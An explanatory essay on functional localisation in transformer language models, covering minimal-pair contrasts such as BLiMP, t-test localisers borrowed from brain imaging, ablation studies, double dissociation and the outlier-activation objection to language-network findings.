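# Locating the parts of a language model that perform a function, and using them to study modular structure

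## What functional localisation is

Given the words "The keys on the cabinet", a language model will normally continue with "are". The verb has to match "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Functional localisation is the search for the parts of a system that carry out a stated function, such as the internal parts of the model that make this verb plural. It works by comparing the system's behaviour under conditions that differ in that function. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) pairs this example with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The two inputs differ only in whether the first noun is singular or plural, so any change inside the model between them is related to that difference.

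English also requires agreement inside a noun phrase, as in "this key" but "these keys". Grammarians call both rules agreement, but a model might handle them with the same parts or with two unrelated mechanisms produced by training. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* and found that the parts were partly shared. Results like this, collected over many functions, are evidence about whether a language model is organised in modules at all.

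### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector begins as an embedding, a learned starting value for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers (28 of them in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta). Each layer holds a set of attention heads and one MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron. Heads and blocks alike read the stream, compute something and add the result back in. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the whole architecture in this way, as a running sum. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$, leaving out some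 rescaling steps, the sum is

$$x_i' = x_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h\big(x_1^{(l-1)},\dots,x_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l)} = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i').$$

An attention head moves information from one token to another. It multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get queries, keys and values. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that queries and keys together determine how strongly one token attends to another, and values determine what information moves. An MLP block updates each position using only that position, as the equations in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) show.

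In "the keys on the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at the last position, where the token is "cabinet". The information that the subject is plural has to get there from "keys", and only attention heads can move it. The MLP blocks might, for example, mark "keys" as plural early on or use the plural subject to make "are" more likely, but we can't tell what they contribute without examining the model.

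An MLP block first expands the stream into a longer hidden vector. Each coordinate of this vector is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. Every neuron $j$ has a fixed output direction $w_j$, and the block adds $\sum_j a_j w_j$ to the stream, where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. A convenient measure of verb agreement is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This difference is above zero when the model gets the sentence right, and it shrinks when somebody damages the parts that matter for agreement.

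Much of the literature is about finding units, each of which is one coordinate of the residual stream at the output of one layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 coordinates and 28 layers, hence 86,016 units, while its MLP blocks contain 229,376 neurons. A unit is the running total of what every earlier head and block has written into that coordinate. The same coordinate one layer later counts as a new unit, although most of its content may be unchanged. A neuron contributes a single term to the sum and writes into all the coordinates at once. Setting a unit to zero therefore removes everything accumulated in that coordinate so far, whereas setting a neuron to zero removes only that neuron's contribution.

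Kryvosheieva and colleagues search units, as do AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) in *The LLM Language Network*, which adapted neuroscientists' test for language areas to language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) search neurons. Hanna and colleagues study larger components (whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and the connections between them. Percentages of shared units and of shared neurons are not comparable, even when they come from the same model.

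### A method from brain imaging

The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers used it to look for the parts of the brain that handle language. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) scanned people while they read ordinary sentences, such as "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG", and lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S". Both require reading and some sounding-out, but only the sentences require people to retrieve word meanings and work out a structure. The scanner tracks blood oxygenation in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and the voxels that respond more to the sentences are the candidate language areas. A localiser is a fixed contrast like this one, used to pick out the parts that respond more to one set of stimuli than to another.

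Sentences may be more interesting than non-words, so the contrast could reflect alertness rather than language. To test this, participants in a second experiment had to remember what they read. Non-words are harder to remember, so any effect of effort should have produced a stronger response to them, but the activations looked much the same as before. In a third experiment, participants heard the material as well as reading it, and the candidate regions again responded more to the sentences.

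The paper differed from earlier work in how it matched regions across people. The usual practice was to align all the brains in a common coordinate system and average them, but people differ in where their language areas sit. Even the most widely shared voxels were active in only 18 of 25 participants, and the regions found by a standard group analysis captured only 34.8% of the individual activations. Fedorenko and colleagues used the group data only to draw broad zones to search, then defined each person's regions as the voxels within those zones that responded to the localiser. The individual maps were stable, with patterns from odd and even scanning runs correlating at 0.52 on average within a person and 0.10 between people. The researchers also left one run out when selecting voxels, so that they could measure the selected voxels on separate data.

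Later brain studies often select a fixed percentage of voxels instead of using a significance threshold. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, a study of children, selects the 10% of voxels in each zone with the highest t-values (the difference between the two average responses, divided by its standard error). The language-model studies adopted this method of ranking everything and keeping the top few per cent.

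The regions that the localiser finds make up what neuroscientists call the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to both speech and print, and to both syntax and word meanings, but far less to arithmetic or music. Forkel and Hagoort (2024) dispute this picture in *Redefining language networks*, arguing that no single cortical area can account for language, which needs widespread networks and the pathways between them. The network can also respond during a task that doesn't require it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network is active when people make sense of pictured events, but that people can do this without it.

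Functional localisation differs between brains and language models in two ways. Human brains share a rough layout, so a zone drawn from one group of people is a fair guide to the next, but separately trained models have no common layout. The 500th coordinate in one model has no particular counterpart in another, so the only way to compare parts across models is to define them by what they respond to or what they do. Causal evidence is also easier to get in models. Hanna and colleagues point out that such evidence about the human brain depends on chance injuries or fairly coarse magnetic stimulation. In a model, a researcher can switch off any set of parts, however scattered, measure the result and put everything back.

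### What counts as a module

A system has functional modularity when different functions depend on separable parts, so that each can fail without the other. This can arise in two ways, and *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) supplied the usual names for them. Architectural modularity is structure that designers build in, for instance by joining separate components for separate jobs. Emergent modularity develops during training in a network that starts without such divisions. Han and colleagues cite image networks trained to recognise both faces and objects, which split on their own into two subnetworks, one for each.

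In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Han and colleagues observe that developers adopted this design largely for efficiency, since most of the parameters go unused for any one token. The design does not guarantee that each expert has a recognisable function, such as handling grammar or arithmetic. Researchers have to test for this with the same methods they use on any other model.

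Researchers have often judged modularity by looking for specialised neurons, ones that respond to a single function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, object that this conflates the claim that individual neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's functions are not separable. The first can be true when the second is false. Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, and later layers perform one function using $a+b$ and another using $a-b$. Neither neuron is specialised, and silencing either one damages both functions. Yet removing only the component of $(a, b)$ along the direction $(1, 1)$ sets the sum to zero and leaves the difference unchanged, which disables the first function without affecting the second. Saha and colleagues found a real case in small recurrent networks trained on a battery of cognitive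 tasks, where ablating neurons failed to separate two tasks but ablating directions suitably rotated relative to the individual neurons succeeded.

Finding information about a function in the activations is also not enough to localise it. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) gave three models questions from four subject areas, including biomedicine and the humanities. A simple classifier could identify the subject area from the activations with more than 85% accuracy. But none of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in a single area, and silencing the neurons most selective for a subject did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others. When the same procedure was applied to English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, roughly 1% of neurons passed the 60% mark, and silencing the neurons most selective for one of these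 did at least 37 times as much damage to it as to the others. The negative result for subject areas is solid for neurons, but given the argument of Saha and colleagues, it leaves open whether biology and history occupy separable directions.

### Single and double dissociation

The usual evidence that two functions are separable comes from the effects of damage. AlKhamissi and colleagues summarise evidence that people whose injuries are confined to the brain's language areas lose much of their ability to use language but largely keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other minds. This pattern, in which damage to one part harms one function and spares another, is called a single dissociation.

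An injury that harms one ability and spares another suggests separate modules, but a system with no modules can produce the same pattern. Suppose that language and arithmetic drew on one common pool of resources, and that language needed 80% of the pool and arithmetic 30%. An injury that left half the pool would disrupt language and spare arithmetic, and the patient would look just like someone with a damaged language module. But no injury to the common pool could disrupt arithmetic and spare language, because any loss large enough to stop arithmetic would also stop language. Neuroscientists therefore ask for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms X but not Y and damage to part B harms Y but not X.

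Han and colleagues ran lesions in both directions on six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they picked the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, replaced their activations with the values they take on an altered version of the problem, and tested the model on the other tasks. Disrupting neurons chosen for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks outside language by less than 0.5%. Disrupting neurons chosen for formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code, lowered accuracy on other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.0% and on everything else by 3.0%. This is the crossed pattern, but it is a matter of degree. The 3.0% loss is small but not zero, and because it is an average over three other domains, it could hide a larger loss in one of them.

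### The order of work

A study that makes such a claim has usually gone through five steps, which the keys on the cabinet can illustrate. First, the researcher defines the function by choosing a contrast ("keys" against "key"), a measure (the logit difference between "are" and "is") and the kind of part to search. Second, they locate the parts by scoring every unit, neuron or component and keeping the highest. Third, they remove those parts and test the model on sentences that weren't used in the selection, to see whether it loses verb agreement and whether it loses anything else. Fourth, they repeat the procedure for the agreement between "these" and "keys" and compare the two sets, by counting shared members or by checking whether damage to one set harms the other rule. Finally, they interpret the results. The interpretation depends on all the earlier choices, because two rules that share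 few neurons may still share whole attention heads, or directions that no list of neurons would reveal.

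## Defining the function and choosing what to search

The function a study localises is whatever differs between the two sets of inputs it compares. Whether the researcher calls this difference grammar or knowledge does not affect which parts the study identifies.

Fedorenko and colleagues contrasted sentences with non-words. The two differ in word meaning, in grammatical structure, in whether they describe an event and in how familiar the letter strings are. For a language model they also differ in token count, because an unfamiliar string usually breaks into more tokens than a common word does. A unit that responds to any of these differences will pass the test. The contrast therefore suits a search for everything that distinguishes language from strings of letters, but it can't single out one rule.

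Comparing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical version of it gives a much narrower contrast. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) pairs "The cats annoy Tim" with "The cats annoys Tim", which differs only in the verb ending. Units that respond differently to the two sentences are reacting to the agreement or to its absence, but they may not be the units that produce agreement when the model writes. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who rely on this contrast, acknowledge that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations.

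Comparing "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which are both grammatical, identifies the parts that carry the subject's number to the verb. Comparing two arithmetic problems with different answers identifies the parts that read the digits, compute the answer and write the result. It does not identify parts that do identical work on both problems.

A contrast can also fail to isolate the function it is named for. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) includes multiple-choice science questions among its tasks, as examples that depend on knowledge. The altered version of each question lists the same options in a different order, so the correct letter changes, but the question and the facts needed to answer it do not. The parts of the model that recall the science probably behave much the same on both versions, so the contrast should mainly find the parts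 that track the correct option's position and turn it into a letter.

### BLiMP and its counterparts

Many studies of grammar use sentences from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the property under study. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 paradigms, which are grouped into 12 broader phenomena. (*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) and *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) give 13 phenomena, but the benchmark's own table lists 12.) Some pairs test agreement, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself". Others test where a word like "ever" may appear, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" against "The truck has ever tipped over". Others test which phrases can move to the front of a question.

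Linguists wrote a template for each phenomenon, and a script filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Each item has grammatical and semantic labels, which let the script choose a suitable subject for each verb. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. An item can be more than one word, and "drop by" counts as one item just as "visit" does, so a researcher who needs equal numbers of tokens has to filter the pairs. To check the pairs, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five from each phenomenon. The majority chose the intended sentence 96.4% of the time, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time.

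Researchers have since built similar sets in other languages. RuBLiMP has 45 phenomena for Russian, and SLING has 38 for Chinese. An earlier Chinese set, CLiMP, has 16 sets of 1,000 pairs, and a German one has 82,711 samples covering eight phenomena. The phenomena covered depend on the language. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* attributes CLiMP's smaller range to Mandarin having less inflection than English. SLING tests agreement between nouns and classifiers, the words that go between a numeral and a noun in Chinese. MultiBLiMP covers less within each language but has pairs for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages.

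### Building a pair and repairing it

A researcher looking for the units that respond to verb agreement might start with an acceptable sentence, "The keys on the cabinet are old", and change one word to break only the agreement rule, giving "The keys on the cabinet is old". The two sentences have the same length, and the noun just before the verb, "cabinet", is not its subject, so knowing which word pairs are common won't reveal which sentence is acceptable. The researcher then fills the same sentence frame with other words to make 500 pairs.

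Word frequency is confounded with grammaticality in these materials. Every subject is plural, so every grammatical sentence contains "are" and every ungrammatical one contains "is", which is the more common word. A unit that merely responds more to the rarer verb will separate the two conditions perfectly.

The repair is to add mirror-image pairs with singular subjects: "The key on the cabinets is old" against "The key on the cabinets are old". Suppose that a unit's activation rises by $f$ when the verb is "are" and by $g$ when the verb agrees with its subject. In the plural pairs, the grammatical sentence exceeds the ungrammatical one by $g+f$. In the singular pairs the excess is $g-f$. With equal numbers of each, the average is

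$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(g+f)+(g-f)\big] = g,$$

and the frequency effect has gone. This works as long as the two effects simply add.

In every grammatical sentence so far, the verb disagrees in number with the nearest noun ("cabinet are", "cabinets is"), and in every ungrammatical one it agrees, so a unit that responds to this mismatch would look like a unit for subject-verb agreement. Adding pairs in which both nouns have the same number, such as "The keys on the cabinets are old" and "The keys on the cabinets is old", reverses this pattern and cancels its effect too.

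Sometimes no mirror image exists, and the researcher has to match words instead. To test whether their agreement units also react when a sentence changes meaning but stays grammatical, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the first noun or verb of grammatical BLiMP sentences with another of similar length (within three characters) and frequency (within one unit on the Zipf scale). One Zipf unit is a factor of ten, so the frequency match is fairly loose. They also checked a sample of 15 pairs from each set by hand, because a new verb can make the sentence ungrammatical, as when "dine" replaces "devour" in "the guests devour a meal."

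### Why templates must vary

Templates make it easy to control a contrast, but they can also let a model choose correctly by using a shortcut. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) examines BLiMP's six phenomena for subject-verb agreement. In four of them, the verb directly follows its subject, so a program could choose correctly using only counts of neighbouring word pairs. In the other two, a distracting noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model could make the verb agree with the first noun without identifying the subject.

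The parts found with such pairs might therefore implement either grammatical agreement or the shortcut. More pairs from the same template won't show which. The researcher needs sentences where the two rules require different verb forms, such as "Beside the cabinet the keys are dusty", in which the subject is the second noun.

To control for template effects, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only the grammatical sentences of each phenomenon, randomly labeled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the search on two separate halves of this data. The two searches shared only 1.03% of their selected units. This is good evidence that the search doesn't simply select units that stand out in any contrast, for instance because their activations are unusually large. The control can't test for the leftmost-noun shortcut, because random labels track neither the shortcut nor the grammatical rule.

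Random filling also produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this is harmless, since both members of a pair are equally implausible and any difference between them must come from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility could interact with the grammatical contrast, and they cite research in which implausibility may have affected judgements even when people only had to choose between two sentences. Their reply seems logically right to me, because subtraction removes an effect only if it adds the same amount to both sentences. Neither paper measures how large the interaction is in a language model.

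### Clean and corrupted prompts

Studies that trace how a model produces an answer use prompts that end just before the answer. A corrupted prompt keeps the form of the clean one but changes the answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" can be corrupted to "The key on the cabinet". The researcher also needs a score for the model's preference, and Hanna and colleagues advise a continuous one. A right-or-wrong score would miss damage too small to change the model's top answer, and it doesn't supply the gradients that the faster search methods need.

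The usual choice is the logit difference. Because of the way softmax works, it equals the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{are}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{is}) = \log\frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}.$$

Suppose that damage makes the model favour "were", lowering the probability of "are" from 0.6 to 0.06 and that of "is" from 0.1 to 0.01. The ratio is still six to one, so the logit difference stays the same, but the difference in probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The logit difference measures the choice between singular and plural, while the probability difference also depends on how likely the model is to use either word.

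Probabilities are more convenient when several answers are correct. For "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18", Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all endings above 42 and subtract the probabilities of the rest. Li and Subramani use only the log-probability of the correct answer. This measure would fall in the "were" example even though the model's handling of grammatical number is intact.

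Tokenization also limits which prompt pairs can be used. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) keeps only pairs whose prompts have the same number of tokens, because its method swaps activations between the two prompts position by position. It also requires the two correct answers to begin with different tokens, because it scores only the first token of each answer. Llama-3 treats a number of up to three digits as one token, but Gemma-2 splits it into digits, so in Gemma-2 the answers 27 and 28 would begin with the same token. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues ran their purely numerical task only on Llama-3.

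### Ability and separable subtasks

The model must be able to do the task, or there may be no behaviour to localise. In the study by Kisako and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.8% of the agreement prompts correctly but only 11.4% of the school word problems, so the parts found for word problems are much less trustworthy. Weak performance also makes later tests unreliable if they divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. When the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, this gap is close to zero, so small fluctuations produce enormous results.

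A task should also be divisible into subtasks. To answer "2 * 1 + 3", a model has to read the symbols, calculate and write a number, and a search on this task alone can't separate these three steps. Kisako and colleagues therefore use the same expressions in several prompts. In one, the model must give the answer, 5. In another, it must spell out the expression as "two times one plus three", which requires reading the symbols but no calculation. They also write the expressions in words and have the model give either the answer, "five", or the formula in digits.

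Parts that turn up whenever the model has to calculate, in digits or in words, are better candidates for arithmetic than parts that turn up whenever the prompt contains digits, which are probably involved in reading digits. The study found that calculation mattered more than format. A weakness of the spelling task is that the model can produce the first token, "two", by translating the first digit and ignoring the rest. Kisako and colleagues later rescored the parts on complete answers and got broadly similar results for spelling, but they did not repeat the search.

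### What to search

The remaining choice is which kind of part to search. In the table, the numbers of neurons, heads and blocks cover the five main models in Li and Subramani, which have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The numbers of units and weights cover the seven models in Kryvosheieva and colleagues.

| Part | Number in one model | In its favour | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream units | 67,584 to 131,072 | Easy to record; include the work of heads and MLP blocks alike | Which head or block wrote the value |
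| MLP neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 | Can separate functions within one block | The work of attention heads; functions spread over many neurons |
| Attention heads | 208 to 1,152 | Few enough to test singly; they alone move information between tokens | Different jobs done by one head |
| Whole MLP blocks | 26 to 36 | Very quick to test | Thousands of neurons, which count as one part |
| Edges (connections between components) | About 27,000 to 690,000 | Show the route that information takes | What information travels along the route |
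| Learned features | Set by whoever trains them | May match recognisable concepts better than neurons do | Whatever the training failed to capture |
| Weights | 1.5 to 7.2 billion | Belong to the model itself, whatever the input | On which inputs each weight matters |

Each head or block can pass its output to every later one, so a model with $n$ components has roughly $n^2/2$ edges. The smallest model in the table has 234 components and the largest has 1,188, which gives the range of edge counts shown. Two functions may use the same head but send its output to different places. A search over edges can distinguish them, but a search over whole components can't, because including a head amounts to including all its outgoing edges.

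Weights are the hardest to test fairly because setting a weight to zero may harm the model for reasons unrelated to the function. A researcher can replace an activation with its value on another prompt, which keeps it within its normal range, but Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent for weights. Learned features are directions that a separately trained network extracts from the activations. Using them requires training that network and introduces its errors into the analysis.

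The same name can refer to different parts of a model in different papers. Hanna and colleagues use "neurons" for the coordinates of what an attention head or MLP block adds to the residual stream, and they score each coordinate separately. These coordinates are neither units nor the neurons inside an MLP block. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, and each writes 2,304 coordinates. That makes 539,136 coordinates to score, more than twice the model's number of MLP neurons.

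Whether two functions appear to share parts of a model can depend on the size of the parts being searched. Each MLP block of Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. If one rule depends on 50 neurons in a block and another rule depends on a different 50 in the same block, a search over blocks will show overlap but a search over neurons will not. In real tasks, Li and Subramani found that whole components overlapped heavily, while neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks.

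## Finding units by how strongly they respond

The localiser from brain imaging compares responses to sentences with responses to non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted it to rank every unit in a language model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues later applied the same procedure to rules of grammar.

### The t-test localiser

The materials are 240 strings of 12 non-words and 240 sentences of 12 words, such as "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy". The model reads each item, and the researcher records the output of every layer at the last token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, so each item yields 131,072 numbers, one for each unit.

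The researcher takes the absolute value of each number, so that a strong negative activation counts as a strong response. Then they compute Welch's t for each unit:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the unit's mean absolute activation on sentences, $s_S$ is the standard deviation and $n_S$ is the number of sentences. The subscript $N$ marks the same quantities for non-words. The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how much the difference in means would vary if the researcher drew other sentences and non-words. Welch's version of the test allows the two conditions to have different spreads.

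For example, a unit might have a mean absolute activation of 1.2 on sentences (standard deviation 0.5) and 0.9 on non-words (standard deviation 0.4). The difference is 0.3, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/240 + 0.16/240} = 0.0413$, and $t$ is about 7.3. The researcher computes $t$ for all 131,072 units, ranks them by it and keeps the top 1%, or 1,310 units. A unit that responds more strongly to non-words has a negative $t$ and ranks near the bottom.

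Taking absolute values can make the search miss units that respond to the two conditions with opposite signs. For example, a unit that averages −2 on sentences and +2 on non-words, with little spread, separates the conditions perfectly. But its response is equally strong in both, so its $t$ is close to zero.

Truncating the items also affects what the contrast measures. Non-words break into more tokens than ordinary words, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every item off after 12 tokens. This keeps most of a sentence but may remove more than half of a string of non-words. The last remaining token is then usually a whole word in a sentence, but often a fragment from the middle of a non-word in a non-word string. A unit that responds to whole words, or just to common tokens, could therefore rank highly without processing sentence structure. But the selected units also respond less to scrambled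 lists of real words than to sentences, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### What happens when the units are removed

To test whether the selected units matter, AlKhamissi and colleagues set them to zero in ten models, the largest of which was Llama-2-13B. They removed 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of all units and tested the models on three benchmarks: BLiMP, SyntaxGym (30 further tests of grammar) and GLUE (eight broader tasks, including judging the sentiment of a sentence). As a control, they removed equal numbers of random units from outside the selected set, with three random draws per model.

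The scores below are averages over the three benchmarks, in per cent. The last row averages over all ten models.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mean of ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

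Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered the mean by 12 points, while removing as many random units lowered it by 0.3. AlKhamissi and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.8 and 0.1, measured as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.8 is large. With the top 1% removed, six of the ten models scored below 57% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. Given "The quick brown fox", the damaged Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With random units removed, it finished the sentence normally.

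The effect of a small lesion varied a lot between models. Gemma-2B lost 24 points with 46 units removed, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than two points with 163 removed. The decline could also be abrupt. Llama-2-13B still averaged 59.8% with 0.25% of its units removed, but only 34.8% with 0.5% removed.

All three benchmarks test language, so these results can't show that the damage was confined to language. Testing this would be hard, because a model that can't read the question will also fail at arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that models without their language units could not do any task presented in words. But the same failure would occur if the lesion had removed something the model needs for all processing, not just for language.

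### The outlier objection

Language models contain a few outlier units, whose activations can be 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Models depend on these units heavily, and even storing their values at lower precision, as engineers do to save memory, can ruin performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a search based on differences in activation will tend to select these units because their values are large in general. In their explanation, setting the units to zero then breaks the model, and the researcher mistakes this for the loss of a language network.

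The most extreme outliers are called massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work, in which an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. In the models studied there, massive activations first appeared in the MLP block of the first layer, and the residual stream carried them through the middle layers. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), outliers in layer outputs occur in a few fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

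Outlier coordinates persist across layers, and each coordinate counts as a new unit at every layer, so a single outlier coordinate in a model with 32 layers could contribute many units to the selected set. Zeroing it at just one early layer might be enough to cause the damage, since later layers mostly receive the large value from the residual stream and don't produce it again.

The part of the objection that concerns selection can be checked with algebra. If someone multiplies all of a unit's activations by a positive constant $c$, the two means and the two standard deviations are multiplied by $c$ as well:

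$$t' = \frac{c\,(\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N)}{\sqrt{c^2 s_S^2/n_S + c^2 s_N^2/n_N}} = t$$

Multiplying the invented unit's responses by 20 gives means of 24 and 18 and standard deviations of 10 and 8. The difference in means grows from 0.3 to 6, but $t$ is still about 7.3. Hanna and colleagues say that ranking units by raw differences would favour outliers. Ranking by $t$ avoids favouring a unit only because its responses are large.

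Taking the absolute value does give some outliers an advantage, though. For example, two units might both have normally distributed activations with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.5 higher on sentences than on non-words. If the first unit's mean rises from 0 to 0.5, about half of its values on non-words are negative. Taking absolute values makes them positive, so the mean magnitude rises only from 0.80 to 0.90 and $t$ is about 1.7. If the second unit's mean rises from 20 to 20.5, all its values are already positive, so the mean magnitude rises by the full 0.5 and $t$ is about 5.5. An outlier that always has the same sign and stays far from zero relative to its own spread is like the second unit, but it gets a high $t$ only if it responds to the contrast by moving further from zero.

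The localiser can correctly select an outlier unit whose activation differs between sentences and non-words, but removing that unit will do far more damage than its role in language would explain. The localiser measures activations only at the last token, whereas an ablation normally sets the unit to zero at every token. The localiser might therefore select a unit for a modest difference at the last token, and the ablation would also erase the unit's enormous value at the first token.

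One of the random controls suggests that this danger is real. Removing a random 0.5% of units from Gemma-2B lowered its score by less than one point, averaged over three draws, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. A single draw that included an indispensable unit would explain the jump, although the averages alone can't confirm it. All these units came from outside the selected set, so severely damaging this model's language performance did not require removing the units most selective for language.

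*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gives some evidence that outliers serve a function and are not just a numerical accident. The models it describes have 160 and 290 million parameters and an altered residual stream, and they decode from a protected channel. The familiar outlier formed again inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger. But a function that every kind of processing needs would not make these units a language network.

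### Which controls answer it

Ablating randomly chosen units is a weak control for outliers, because outliers are so rare that a uniform random draw will usually miss them, while a selected set may contain several.

The shuffled-label control of Kryvosheieva and colleagues is consistent with the algebra. Its overlap of 1.03% is what chance would produce, since two random selections of 1% of the units share about 1% of their members. But the control can't rule out outliers that track the real contrast, because shuffling the labels destroys that contrast.

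Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated their ablations with each unit set to its average value instead of zero, and ablating the selected units still did more harm than ablating random ones. This is the best available evidence against the objection, because replacing a unit with its mean preserves its usual level and removes only its variation. If the damage came from losing a large constant value, most of it should have disappeared. The result is limited as a defence of the language localiser because the units were selected using grammatical contrasts rather than a contrast between sentences and non-words. Also, if an outlier is huge at the first token but small elsewhere, using one average for all positions would still erase that difference.

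To test this directly, a researcher could list a model's outlier coordinates and count how many of the selected units belong to them, then ablate the outliers alone, the selected units without the outliers, and a set of non-selective units matched to the selected ones in magnitude. If ablating the selected units still caused most of the damage with the outliers left intact, Hanna and colleagues would be wrong about these results. On present evidence, their argument does not explain why the t-test selects the units it does, but it remains a serious alternative explanation of the damage. The concern is greatest for models like Gemma-2B, where removing a few dozen units is enough to cause the damage.

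### Comparing a function with other functions

Even a unit with no outlier behaviour might have an equally high $t$ for subject-verb agreement and every other grammatical rule. A t-test on a single contrast can't distinguish this unit from one that responds only to agreement. Duan and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a Syntactic Sensitivity Index. As Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it, the index measures how strongly a unit separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon, compared with other phenomena.

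Suppose unit A has a $t$ of 8 for agreement and for every other phenomenon, while unit B has a $t$ of 6 for agreement and 0 for everything else. The t-test localiser ranks A above B for agreement, but a relative score ranks B higher, which is better if the aim is to find specialised units.

Relative scores are risky for a study of modularity because they rank a unit lower if it serves several functions. The sets they select for different functions will therefore tend to overlap little, however the model is organised. The t-test on separate contrasts is not biased towards shared or unshared units, so it is the better choice for testing whether two rules use the same units.

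Duan and colleagues also ablated the high-scoring units and found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, increased on grammatical sentences. This shows that the units matter to prediction, but without a comparison between phenomena, it doesn't show that each set of units matters most to its own phenomenon.

### Neurons for particular languages

Research on multilingual models uses another kind of score, which compares many languages at once. Tang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 under the name language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each MLP neuron, they computed the share of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation was above zero. Call this share $p_k$. Dividing by the total over all languages turns the shares into a distribution, and the score is the entropy of that distribution:

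$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. With four languages, a neuron that is active on 40% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of about 0.33, using natural logarithms. A neuron that is equally active in all four has the maximum entropy, 1.39.

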